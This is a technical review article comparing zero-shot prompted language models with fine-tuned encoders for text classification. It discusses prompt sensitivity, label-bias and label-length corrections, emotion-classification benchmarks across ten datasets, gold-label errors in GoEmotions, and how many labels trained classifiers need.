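Most classification tasks have a few labels with ordinary names, and models rarely invent labels for them. In *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds. Exploring Model Label Variation*, Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy (2023) tested four open models that are now several generations old. On tasks with two or three labels, such as sentiment, fewer than 1% of the models' answers were outside the label list. On a task with five product topics, including "fashion accessories" and "domestic appliances", the rate was 13%. The researchers replaced each invalid answer with the most common label, so some of the models' errors on that task were formatting problems.

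Fine-tuning makes invention rare even when the list of labels is long. Kasliwal and Singh (2026), in *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*, trained decoders with 1, 4 and 8 billion weights to write the topics of messages between buyers and sellers on eBay. The models learned the names of the 112 topics from labelled messages, so the prompt did not need to restrict them to the list. The smallest model wrote a topic it had not been taught for 0.11% of 39,172 test messages, and the largest for 0.26%. The most frequent invention was "shipping-issue", a sensible topic that was not on the list. In live use, their software replaces such labels with the nearest permitted topic or drops them.

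The largest decoder also scored 12 to 13 macro-F1 points higher on these messages than a fine-tuned DeBERTa, which can't invent labels. GPT-4o had supplied the gold labels, so the comparison measures how well each model reproduces GPT-4o's choices. Invented topics affected about one message in 400, too few to matter much to either score.

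## Sentiment, news and emotion under ten wordings of the prompt

Models rarely give a label that isn't on the list when the list is short and the label names are ordinary, as in classifying the sentiment of a film review, the topic of a news article or the emotion in a sentence. The wording of the prompt has looked like a bigger problem on these tasks, because some of the best-known results on prompting show that a trivial change in wording can move a model's accuracy by tens of points.

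### Swings of 39 and 76 points

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, tested GPT-2 and three sizes of GPT-3, before developers routinely trained such models to follow instructions. Their prompt for film reviews contained no instruction at all. It consisted of a few reviews, each followed by "Sentiment: Positive" or "Sentiment: Negative", and then the review to classify. With four examples, changing only their order moved the accuracy of the smallest GPT-3 from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%. (People sometimes quote this paper for swings of 30 points. That figure is the improvement from a correction for label bias, described below.)

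Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases. The models favoured labels that were frequent among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in their original training text. When the prompt gave three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. On a topic classification task with classes of equal size, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

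Two years later, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the format of the prompt, such as its colons, spaces and capital letters. They tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B and GPT-3.5 on 53 tasks. Unlike the GPT-3 prompt for film reviews, these prompts contained an instruction and one or five examples. The difference between the best and worst of ten random formats reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, but the median was 7.5.

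In a task that involved sorting passages into four types of stereotype, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised the model's accuracy from 4% to 83%. Random guessing would give about 25%, so the model probably scored 4% because it gave nearly every passage the same wrong label, and that score is weak evidence of how hard the passages were. The median is a better guide to what a user would normally see, but it also depends on how many formats the researchers try, because a larger sample is more likely to include a very bad one.

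### Ten minimal prompts and ten full ones

Many prompts in this literature derive from the original GPT-3 paper and barely describe the task. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (February 2026), Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues examined whether this vagueness causes much of the reported prompt sensitivity.

The study used three text classification datasets: film reviews with two labels (SST-2), news articles with four topics (AG News) and descriptions of experiences with seven emotions (ISEAR). It also used four multiple-choice datasets, with questions ranging from school science to professional subjects. The models were LLaMA-2-13B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B, Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. All are small and well behind the best models of late 2026. The next section covers how stable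 those best models are across prompts, alongside the emotion datasets.

For each dataset, Pecher and colleagues compared ten minimal prompts with ten full ones. A minimal prompt for a film review is the review followed by an unfinished sentence, such as "All in all, the film was". A full prompt states the task and lists the labels, but never defines them, for example "Determine sentiment of the sentence using following options: negative; positive." The minimal prompts for multiple-choice questions showed the possible answers but included no clear instruction to reply with a letter.

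Prompt sensitivity in the strict sense is the variation in accuracy among the ten prompts of one kind. It excludes the change in accuracy from minimal to full prompts, because full prompts add information about the task. On the multiple-choice datasets, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 points on average across the minimal prompts and by only 2 to 3 across the full ones. Mean accuracy was only 3 points higher with the full prompts. This pattern would arise if most minimal prompts worked about as well as the full ones and a few failed badly.

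The text classification results are less consistent. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, full prompts usually gave higher and steadier accuracy, but on AG News they did worse than minimal prompts for every model. With LLaMA-3.2-3B and LLaMA-2-13B, full prompts sometimes did worse on reviews and emotions too, and in several cases their results also varied more. Pecher and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen AG News in training, or that small and old models handle longer instructions poorly, but they tested neither explanation. Most of the exceptions disappeared in the versions trained to follow instructions, but the one on AG News remained.

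The minimal prompts may have worked well on news because the topic labels complete them naturally. One prompt ends with "This topic is about", which "sports" or "business" can easily follow. Sentiment labels are a less natural fit, since few people would end a film review by calling the film "positive".

These comparisons use label scoring. Pecher and colleagues also let the models write up to 50 tokens and searched the text for a label. With this method, minimal prompts often scored below chance. This is because a model may continue the review without writing "positive" or "negative", and the program counts a reply with no label, or with two, as wrong.

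### When every label is unlikely

Pecher and colleagues explain the instability of minimal prompts by the probabilities of the labels. Suppose a model reads a mildly favourable review and assigns these invented probabilities to the next word:

| Prompt | "positive" | "negative" | All other words | Label chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All in all, the film was" | 0.00004 | 0.00006 | 0.99990 | negative |
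| "In summary, the film was" | 0.00005 | 0.00003 | 0.99992 | positive |
| Full prompt listing both labels | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.05 | positive |

After either of the first two prompts, the model predicts words like "good", "long" or "a". Label scoring compares only the probabilities of the two labels, which are both close to zero. A shift of a few hundred-thousandths, too small to notice in the model's ordinary output, reverses the answer. The full prompt puts most of the probability on the two labels, and a small change in wording is unlikely to close the gap between their probabilities.

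The measured probabilities were often far smaller than the invented ones. With minimal prompts, they ranged from about 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻³¹. Prompts that gave the labels a higher average probability also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.757 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 0.532 for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 0.337 for LLaMA-2-13B. Label probability therefore accounts for 57% of the variation in accuracy for the first model and 11% for the last. Some of the correlation may arise because full prompts score higher on both measures. Still, these probabilities can be computed without gold labels, so a user could check them before choosing a prompt.

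Pecher and colleagues describe choices between such tiny probabilities as more or less random. That seems too strong, because label scoring depends on the ratio between the probabilities, which can be informative even when both are very small. LLaMA-3.2-3B classified film reviews well even when the probabilities of both labels were low.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a separate classifier, called a probe, on each layer's internal numbers to predict the gold label. From the middle layers onwards, the probes did well on reviews and news, and the kind of prompt made little difference. On emotions, the probes did better with full prompts, and on the multiple-choice datasets they scored about 10 points lower with minimal prompts. So for reviews and news, a minimal prompt mostly leaves the relevant information in place but makes the model worse at outputting the label. For harder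 tasks, it also affects the earlier processing.

A probe is also a classifier trained on thousands of gold labels, though, so its success doesn't prove that the model had already identified the right label. The probe may have learned the annotators' boundary between classes from those labels, as a fine-tuned encoder does.

### Correcting a preference for one label

The empty-ticket correction in the experiments on option names is a version of a method that Zhao and colleagues introduced. They replaced the text with an input with no content, such as "N/A", and divided each label's probability by its probability for that input. With one of their prompts for film reviews, GPT-3 rated "N/A" 61.8% positive. With two labels, the division amounts to moving the cut-off for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.618, so a review that the model rated 58% positive would become negative. On another prompt, the model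 could tell good reviews from bad ones but was using the wrong cut-off. With the best possible cut-off, 0.68, it would have classified 94% of the reviews correctly.

Zhao and colleagues averaged the results for three empty inputs to make the estimate steadier. On AG News, with no examples in the prompt, the correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9%, the 30-point gain reported in the abstract. On a 14-topic task, it raised accuracy from 22.0% to 59.7%.

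The correction also helped in Pecher and colleagues' experiments. It multiplies each label's probability by a fixed number and adds no information about the text, so it could not recover much accuracy if the original ratios between the labels' probabilities were random.

Adding two labelled examples per class to the prompt gave the largest and most consistent improvement overall, for both minimal and full prompts, and worked best with models trained to follow instructions. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, label-bias correction was 1.5 points ahead of the examples on film reviews but 8 points behind on news. Combining the two methods added little, which suggests that they address the same problem.

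Label-bias correction needs no labelled texts, but it does need the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Adding examples to the prompt works with any model, but it requires 4 labelled texts for film reviews and 14 for the seven emotions, and the result is no longer zero-shot. The examples can also introduce new biases, as the early GPT-3 results showed. Using the same number for each class prevents one label from being more frequent, but the model may still favour the label that comes last. Pecher and colleagues report how much accuracy varied across wordings, but not how much it varied with the choice of examples.

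### Long labels and single characters

Many label names consist of several tokens, which creates a further bias. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) examined this bias on eight datasets in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*. Without a correction for length, Llama 3.1 chose short names such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often on questions from Yahoo. The usual correction divides by length, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This inflates the score of labels such as "Business & Finance", because "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &".

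Suppose someone asks how much sleep a teenager needs (all the numbers are invented). The model gives "Health" a probability of 0.05, and the three tokens of "Business & Finance" 0.02, 0.90 and 0.98:

| | Health | Business & Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the token probabilities | 0.050 | 0.018 |
| Geometric mean | 0.050 | 0.260 |
| Geometric mean for an empty input | 0.020 | 0.298 |
| Geometric mean divided by its value for the empty input | 2.50 | 0.87 |

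Taking the geometric mean gives the absurd label the highest score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense divide each label's geometric mean by its geometric mean for an empty input, which makes "Health" the top label again. With five examples in the prompt, their method beat the next best one by 6.9 to 8.8 macro-F1 points, depending on the model. On a dataset of messages from 20 discussion groups, it raised Llama 3.1's score from 43 to 68.

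The correction hurt performance on easier tasks. On AG News, Llama 3.1 scored 78.0 with the correction and 83.8 with the plain product. The prompts deliberately left out instructions and lists of labels, so they were minimal in Pecher and colleagues' sense. The correction's gains might well be smaller with a prompt that lists the labels.

A prompt that includes several examples needs a separator between them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tested 30 punctuation marks and symbols as separators on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. The best separator beat the worst by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, had the widest range, from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with "@".

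GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over the 30 separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of that variance, so most separators gave similar results and a few gave much worse ones. Stating in the prompt which character separates the examples raised Qwen's accuracy by 14.2 points. This fits the view that unclear prompts cause much of the problem, although zero-shot prompts have no examples to separate.

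### Is the fault in the model, the prompt or the scoring?

Pecher and colleagues attribute much of prompt sensitivity to vague prompts, while some other researchers treat it as a defect of language models. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) instead blame the methods for scoring answers. They gave seven models the same questions under 12 prompt templates. With label scoring, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when the model wrote out its answer and a second model judged whether it matched the correct one.

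The lowest score under label scoring, 25%, is about what guessing would achieve with four options. Gemma could evidently classify most of the texts correctly, but label scoring failed to extract its answers under some templates. However, the second model was given the correct answer, which isn't available when classifying new texts. A user still needs a way to read out the model's answer, and the system's accuracy depends partly on how reliable that readout is.

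Accuracy can also stay the same across wordings while individual answers change. If two wordings each classify 80 of 100 tickets correctly, but only 70 of those tickets are the same, then 20 tickets have gone from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In a check by human annotators, Hua and colleagues found that all 12 templates gave the same verdict, right or wrong, on only 73% of the questions. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found that, on average across four models, 54% of the variation in individual results came from the interaction between wording and text, meaning that a wording that helped with one text hurt with another.

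Clear instructions do not completely remove a model's sensitivity to the wording of the prompt. Meng, Cao and Pottinger (2025), in *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning*, asked a model to label a table column containing the value "on-schedule". Two prompts that both stated the task and listed the labels produced different answers, "Status Type" and "Date". Fine-tuning the model with a single prompt template didn't solve the problem, but training on several templates made the results much steadier. A fine-tuned encoder doesn't have this problem because it receives only the text, with no instruction to reword.

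More capable models can also be sensitive to changes in the prompt. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which now have newer successors, on six multiple-choice benchmarks with prompts that asked for the answer letter. GPT-5's reasoning was set to a minimum. Rewording the questions lowered scores by at most 0.38 points on average for Claude and 5.66 for GPT-5. Typos and spacing errors lowered them by 6.49 and 9.32 points, respectively, but those errors test how a model handles messy input rather than how it responds to an equivalent instruction.

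The evidence supports Pecher and colleagues on the largest swings, many of which came from prompts or scoring methods that failed to elicit a usable label. Their case is weaker for the smaller differences that remain between clear prompts, and weakest for individual texts. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports that, across 132,000 prompt variations, prompts with higher average accuracy are also more stable. This would be expected whichever side is right, because a prompt that fails under slight changes has a lower average.

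The remaining spread of 2 or 3 points is small next to the gaps on specialised text and cannot account for ConfliBERT's 14-point lead over Gemini on terrorist attacks, although Pecher and colleagues' tasks were easier and none of them depended on an elaborate codebook. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 64 prompt variants. Explicit classification rules had the largest association with agreement between models and human annotators, at about 3 points, followed by standard wording for the labels at 1.6 and assigning the model a role at 1.3. The gain from rules points to label misalignment more than to prompt sensitivity.

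### Why a prompt chosen with gold labels isn't zero-shot

A user who wants the best wording can try ten on texts with gold labels and keep the one that scores highest. This is a limited form of training, because the labels determine which of ten classifiers the user gets. It still looks like zero-shot prompting, because the model's weights don't change and the final prompt contains no examples.

Reporting the best wording's score on the same texts used to choose it also inflates the result. If ten wordings would each be right on 80% of tickets in the long run, their scores on a sample of 100 tickets will typically be off by about 4 points in either direction. If these errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 86% by luck alone. The real inflation is smaller, because the same tickets tend to be hard under every wording. Testing the chosen wording on new tickets removes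 the inflation, but the choice still depended on gold labels.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, measured how much the choice of wording depends on having plenty of labels. They asked nine models, from a small GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3, to complete facts such as Dante's birthplace, with about 12 wordings for each kind of fact. Wordings chosen with only five labelled examples achieved 20% to 40% of the possible improvement over an average wording, and for most model sizes they beat the average one only about 56% of the time. Wordings chosen with many additional labels scored 5 to 7 points higher, and earlier studies had reported such results as few-shot learning.

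The same reasoning applies to zero-shot prompts, including those that software optimises against gold labels. Perez and colleagues argue that labels used to choose a prompt should count as training data. Someone with 200 labelled tickets can use them to pick a wording or to fine-tune an encoder. In a fair comparison, both methods would use all 200.

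## Emotions in ten datasets and five languages

Piccolo and colleagues ran every zero-shot system with four wordings and averaged the scores, because choosing the best wording uses gold labels. They compared these averages with the scores of encoders fine-tuned on each dataset in turn. On average, the gap between prompting and training nearly disappeared.

The task was to label each text as expressing joy, sadness, anger or fear. The ten datasets contain tweets, Reddit and Facebook posts and online comments in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. Piccolo and colleagues left out texts with more than one of the four emotions, which left 66,619 texts, 12,633 of them for testing.

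Three of the zero-shot systems are decision models: Jev, OpenAI Decisions and Strands Decider 2B, a small open model. The other two, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.5-2B, are general language models and replied with the name of an emotion. All five received the same question in Italian, whatever the language of the text, with a short description of each emotion. The description of joy, for instance, included amusement, affection and appreciation.

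The trained classifiers were two multilingual encoders, tabularisai and XLM-EMO. Their developers had already trained them to recognise emotions, tabularisai on synthetic texts and XLM-EMO mainly on real ones. Piccolo and colleagues fine-tuned both on each dataset separately, three times with different random seeds. They tested XLM-EMO on only eight datasets because its developers had trained it on SemEval-2018. These are some of the macro-F1 scores:

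| Dataset | Training texts | Jev | GPT-6 Luna | tabularisai, trained on this dataset | tabularisai, trained on another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIGHTER, German | 1,388 | 0.845 | 0.854 | 0.712 | 0.560 |
| EMit, Italian | 1,432 | 0.765 | 0.821 | 0.809 | 0.611 |
| EmoEvent, English | 1,995 | 0.783 | 0.789 | 0.764 | 0.623 |
| EmoEvent, Spanish | 2,569 | 0.817 | 0.796 | 0.820 | 0.678 |
| GoEmotions, English | 24,802 | 0.598 | 0.563 | 0.778 | 0.517 |
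| MultiEmotions-It, Italian | 1,305 | 0.639 | 0.589 | 0.575 | 0.478 |
| SemEval-2018, English | 4,257 | 0.798 | 0.784 | 0.797 | 0.632 |
| SemEval-2018, Spanish | 2,368 | 0.847 | 0.838 | 0.816 | 0.610 |
| Universal Joy, German | 3,532 | 0.486 | 0.502 | 0.512 | 0.408 |
| Universal Joy, French | 3,800 | 0.502 | 0.529 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| Mean | | 0.708 | 0.706 | 0.717 | 0.553 |

OpenAI Decisions averaged 0.707, Strands Decider 0.669 and Qwen3.5-2B 0.571. On its eight datasets, the fine-tuned XLM-EMO averaged 0.690, about one point more than the three best zero-shot systems. OpenAI Decisions runs on GPT-6 Luna and was as accurate as that model, but answered about five times faster.

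### Why a one-point gap is inconclusive

A small test can miss a real difference between two systems, so a non-significant result doesn't show that they are equally good. Piccolo and colleagues therefore also tested for equivalence. They decided that a difference of less than two points would not matter in practice. Two points is about the gap between the best and worst of three training runs of the same encoder. They called two systems equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lay between −2 and +2 points.

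Jev's mean score was 0.9 points below tabularisai's, with an interval from −4.0 to +0.7. The interval includes zero, so the data don't establish a difference. It also extends well below −2, so they don't establish equivalence either. OpenAI Decisions and GPT-6 Luna passed the equivalence test, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.7.

The comparison with the encoders could not realistically have passed, because its intervals were 4.5 to 5.8 points wide and the permitted range was only 4. Piccolo and colleagues calculate that, even with no true difference, they would have needed test sets four to seven times as large. The result was therefore inconclusive mostly because the test sets were too small. More usefully, the data rule out an advantage of more than two points for Jev but are consistent with a deficit of four or five.

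The one-point gap also depends on how the datasets are averaged. Piccolo and colleagues gave each dataset equal weight. If datasets are weighted by their number of test texts, tabularisai leads the three best zero-shot systems by 1.3 to 2.2 points, and the intervals then exclude zero. The two Universal Joy test sets also shift the average in the encoders' favour. Together they contain only three fearful texts, which none of these systems recognised, yet fear makes up a quarter of each macro-F1 score. Without Universal Joy, the three systems range from half a point behind the fine-tuned encoders to 0.4 points ahead.

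### Large gaps in both directions

The three best zero-shot systems beat both fine-tuned encoders by 13 to 16 points on BRIGHTER but lost to them by 17 to 22 on GoEmotions. Jev's average is 1.0 point above tabularisai's if we leave out GoEmotions, and 2.4 points below if we leave out BRIGHTER instead. On the other eight datasets, the difference ranges from 8 points in tabularisai's favour to 6 in Jev's.

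Someone with an eleventh dataset therefore learns little from the average. Piccolo and colleagues estimate what to expect there with a random-effects model, which assumes that each dataset has its own true difference and that these differences vary around a common mean. The 95% prediction interval combines this variation, $\tau$, with the standard error of the mean, SE. In points, for Jev minus tabularisai:

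$$\hat\mu \pm t\sqrt{\tau^2 + \mathrm{SE}^2} \;=\; -1.1 \pm 2.306\sqrt{8.5^2 + 2.8^2} \;\approx\; -1.1 \pm 20.6.$$

On a new dataset, Jev could plausibly score anywhere from 22 points below a fine-tuned encoder to 20 above it. Testing more datasets would give a more precise estimate of the mean difference but would hardly narrow this range, because most of its width comes from real variation between datasets. The range applies only to datasets that resemble these ten, with social-media texts and four broad emotions.

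The amount of training data may explain the variation, but the evidence is mixed. GoEmotions has by far the most training texts and BRIGHTER has few. However, EMit and MultiEmotions-It have about as few as BRIGHTER, and the zero-shot systems had no clear advantage on them. The link between training size and the encoders' advantage also weakens when Piccolo and colleagues leave out GoEmotions.

### Borrowing a classifier trained elsewhere

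Someone with no labelled texts can still use an encoder that somebody else fine-tuned on another dataset. Piccolo and colleagues tested this by running every fine-tuned encoder on all the other datasets. On average, tabularisai lost 16.3 points and XLM-EMO lost 9.5. The three best zero-shot systems beat tabularisai by about 15 points and XLM-EMO by about 8, although the advantage over XLM-EMO may not hold on new datasets.

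The published version of XLM-EMO averaged 0.616, and fine-tuning it on a different dataset from the one in the test lowered that to 0.596. For someone without labels, the published version is the strongest alternative to the zero-shot systems, but the three best of those were about 6 points ahead of it.

*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (Öhman and Koufakou, 2026) examines why the performance of trained classifiers drops so much. Öhman and Koufakou trained one RoBERTa encoder with a separate output layer for each of three datasets: GoEmotions, the English part of BRIGHTER, and XED, which consists of film subtitles. All three layers then labelled the same texts. On 2,765 texts from BRIGHTER, the BRIGHTER layer labelled 71% as containing fear and the GoEmotions layer only 8%. Yet the two layers ranked the texts by fear in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. They differed mainly in how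 fearful a text had to be to get the label, and Öhman and Koufakou trace much of this kind of disagreement to how common each label was in the training data.

If a classifier ranks the texts correctly, moving the cut-off can recover most of the loss. In a further test with separately trained models, a classifier trained on the subtitles averaged an F1 of 0.02 over five emotions on BRIGHTER. With cut-offs chosen on labelled BRIGHTER texts, it reached 0.56, against 0.70 for a classifier trained on BRIGHTER itself. But someone without labels can't choose the cut-offs this way.

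The main problem with surprise was wrong ranking, which no cut-off can correct. The BRIGHTER and XED layers ranked the same texts so differently that one found more surprise in a set of tweets from 2016 and the other in a set from 2017. A trained classifier learns one project's version of an emotion, which helps it on that project's test set but is a handicap elsewhere.

### Stability across the four prompts

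Piccolo and colleagues used four prompts, each with a different wording of the question and a different order of emotions. The standard deviation of macro-F1 across the prompts, averaged over the datasets, was 0.8 points for Jev, 0.9 for OpenAI Decisions, 1.2 for Strands Decider, 1.3 for GPT-6 Luna and 7.3 for Qwen3.5-2B.

When Piccolo and colleagues reran the same four prompts, 4.6% of GPT-6 Luna's answers changed. They attribute a standard deviation of 0.8 points to the prompts and 0.9 points to differences between runs. Prompt wording therefore cannot explain a 20-point loss on GoEmotions or a 14-point win on BRIGHTER.

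Qwen3.5-2B's score depends heavily on the prompt. On MultiEmotions-It, its scores with the best and worst prompts differed by 31 points. It chose the first emotion on the list about a third of the time, where an unbiased model would choose it a quarter of the time. Writing the instructions in the language of the text instead of Italian raised its score by 6.2 points on the German, Spanish and French datasets, but changed the scores of the three best systems by less than one point.

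Label scoring didn't make Qwen3.5-2B any more stable. Strands Decider, which comes from the same base model, was far more stable and scored almost 10 points higher. Its developers trained it on decisions, partly by having it imitate a larger model. In this experiment, prompt sensitivity was mainly a weakness of one small, general-purpose model.

### Wrong gold labels in GoEmotions

Mistakes in the gold labels may account for part of the encoders' lead on GoEmotions. If annotators made the same mistake in the training and test texts, an encoder that repeats it is scored as correct, while a prompted model that reads the text correctly is scored as wrong. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, a 2026 audit of a collection of 400,000 scanned documents, shows this effect. It found frequent errors that were biased in the same direction in the training and test data, and a model trained on that data was confident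 in the wrong labels. Random mistakes don't give encoders this advantage, because they contain no pattern to learn.

GoEmotions is Google's dataset of Reddit comments labelled for 27 emotions and "neutral". Surge AI, which sells data labelling and so has an interest in finding fault, had its own workers check 1,000 random comments and judged 308 of them badly mislabelled. The original annotators had marked "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance and "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." as love. Surge AI says they made such errors because they saw each comment without its context and because, all being from India, they were unfamiliar with American slang and politics.

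A more careful audit reached a milder conclusion. In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024) took comments that humans and GPT-4 had labelled differently and showed crowdworkers both sets of labels without saying which were which. For GoEmotions, 66% of the votes went to GPT-4. But even on these disputed comments, the crowdworkers rated the human labels as inaccurate only 25% of the time, against 14% for GPT-4's, so preferring GPT-4's label didn't always mean they thought the human label was wrong.

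Piccolo and colleagues merged GoEmotions' many positive labels, including love and approval, into joy. Jev put 306 of the 2,034 joy texts under anger and 169 under sadness, while the fine-tuned tabularisai put 126 under anger and 40 under sadness. The difference is 309 texts, or 15% of the class, so an error rate like the one Surge AI reported could in principle account for it.

In practice, it probably covers much less. Confusing two positive emotions no longer counts as an error once both are labelled joy. The encoder labelled only 8% of the joy texts as anger or sadness, so the remaining mistakes must be few or follow a pattern that it could learn. Missed sarcasm could be such a pattern. An encoder that reacts to "Yay" and "favorite" will match the labels of annotators who missed the sarcasm, while a model that recognises the sarcasm will answer "anger" and be marked wrong.

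Merging labels could produce the same errors through label misalignment, even if the annotators made no mistakes. A commenter who agrees that a politician should resign expresses approval, so the gold label becomes joy, though most readers would call the comment angry. Piccolo and colleagues favour an explanation like this but say their data can't prove it.

Jev's F1 for joy was 0.82 against the encoder's 0.93, which directly accounts for only about 3 of the 18 points between them. Fear, with just 89 test texts, accounts for about 7. Some of the misclassified joy texts also lower the scores for anger and sadness. Nobody has rechecked the labels of the texts on which Jev and the encoder disagree.

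Two experiments with cleaner training labels found little effect on scores against the original test labels. Niu and colleagues removed every training comment for which the human annotators and GPT-4 had no label in common, which left 39% of the comments. A BERT encoder trained on those comments scored 0.442 on the original 27-emotion test, the same as one trained on a random sample of equal size. If copying disputed labels raised scores much, the random sample should have given the better score. Öhman and Koufakou had GPT-5.6 Sol correct suspicious labels, and their GoEmotions classifier gained 0.2 points. But they relabelled only 31 of 43,410 training comments, so this result is almost no evidence either way.

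Label errors probably explain some of the encoders' lead on GoEmotions, but the audits don't justify attributing most of it to them.

### Which tasks favour a trained encoder

Piccolo and colleagues used four emotions with familiar names, which suits prompted models. They note that earlier comparisons, often with finer-grained labels, found larger gaps. In *Do LLMs Outperform Fine-tuned Transformers in Emotion Classification?*, Meinert and Koufakou (2026) still found that a zero-shot Llama model consistently performed worse than a fine-tuned RoBERTa on another collection of emotion datasets. Adding labelled examples to the prompt made the Llama model competitive on some of them.

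The kind of label also mattered in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025), which compared nine prompted models with fine-tuned encoders. The 14 test sets cover English and five South Slavic languages, such as Croatian and Slovenian, and the prompts defined each label. On the sentiment of parliamentary speeches, with three labels, only GPT-3.5 and a small DeepSeek model did consistently worse than the encoder. The encoders beat most of the prompted models on the genre of web pages (8 labels) and the topic of news articles (17 labels) and speeches (22 labels).

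The best prompted models still did well. On a scale of 1 to 10, where 1 is best, GPT-5's average rank across all the test sets was 2.3, GPT-4o's was 2.4 and the encoders' was 3.2. The encoders' clearest win was on genre in the South Slavic languages, where each test set had only 80 texts and the researchers had removed the harder cases.

Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues think the encoders did well on genre and topic because those labels follow specific guidelines, which an encoder can learn from examples. This is plausible for genre but less convincing for topic, because the researchers cite the projects behind both topic classifiers as examples of using language models to label texts. If those encoders learned from a language model's labels, we can infer little about human annotators' conventions from their advantage over weaker prompted models.

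Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*, draw the line elsewhere. They argue that encoders are better at tasks with recognisable patterns in the text, and large language models at tasks that require knowledge of the world. Their zero-shot models were Qwen2.5-7B for Chinese and LLaMA-3-8B for English, and for hate speech they added published results for GPT-4o. These are the F1 scores:

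| Task | Best of four encoders | Small prompted model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hate speech | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| The same, disguised with emojis | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| The same, disguised with similar-sounding words | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Legal text in source code | 0.96 | 0.82 | – |
| Malicious code | 1.00 | 0.96 | – |
| True and false statements | 0.76 | 0.86 | – |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the prompted models' poor results on hate speech to coded language that was rare in their training data. The scores only weakly support this explanation. Disguising the messages lowered all the models' scores by similar amounts, and the encoders scored about 10 points higher than GPT-4o whether or not the messages were disguised. A difference between GPT-4o's criteria for hate speech and the annotators' would fit this pattern better.

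The result for true and false statements is easier to explain. An encoder with about 100 million weights has stored few facts, and labelled examples can't teach it facts they don't contain. But labels helped on this task too. A small classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on the internal numbers of a large language model reached 0.90, compared with 0.86 for prompting.

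## Bank requests, hate speech and financial news: how many labels a trained model needs

Piccolo and colleagues trained their encoders on all the training texts in each dataset, but someone deciding whether to pay annotators also wants to know how few labels would be enough. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, trained classifiers on increasing numbers of labels to find how many each needed to overtake Jev. They also examined whether a model's probabilities stay accurate when the mix of incoming texts changes, for instance when a bank suddenly gets four times as many complaints.

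### Five datasets and their lists of options

All five datasets are in English, with gold labels from human annotators. Two of them consist of requests to assistants, labelled by intent, meaning what the user wants done. The last two columns give macro-F1, and DeBERTa had all the training texts:

| Dataset | What the label describes | Labels | Options shown | Training texts | Jev | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
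| HateXplain | Hateful or offensive content in a post | 3 | 3 | 15,330 | 0.514 | 0.703 |
| FPB | Likely effect of financial news on a share price | 3 | 3 | 3,090 | 0.752 | 0.870 |
| TREC-6 | Type of answer a question asks for | 6 | 6 | 4,869 | 0.922 | 0.971 |
| HWU64 | Intent of a request to a home assistant | 64 | 21–22 | 7,871 | 0.908 | 0.939 |
| CLINC150 | Intent of a request to a virtual assistant | 150 | 18–19 | 14,939 | 0.978 | 0.980 |

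Every system chose from the same list of 3 to 22 options, which always included the gold label. For the two intent datasets, Iqbal and colleagues divided the labels into fixed groups and showed only the group containing the gold label. They had first tried listing the gold label with its closest neighbours, but a program could then identify the gold label for 97.6% of CLINC150 requests using the list alone, without the request.

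The fixed groups remove that clue but still make the task easier. A random guess on CLINC150 is right about one time in 19 instead of one in 150, and no system can confuse two intents from different groups. In real use, something has to choose the group first. When Iqbal and colleagues used a simple classifier for this, it chose the wrong group for 6% to 7% of requests, and every system lost 5 to 6 points of accuracy. Every available answer was wrong for the requests put in the wrong group, yet Jev's average confidence on them was 76% to 79%, compared with 42% to 51% for DeBERTa.

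Longer lists of labels may be harder for Jev than for trained classifiers. When Rafe and Das offered all 150 CLINC150 intents plus an "out of scope" option, trained classifiers scored higher. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Jev scored lower than trained classifiers on all five test sets with more than 300 labels.

### Where trained models overtake Jev

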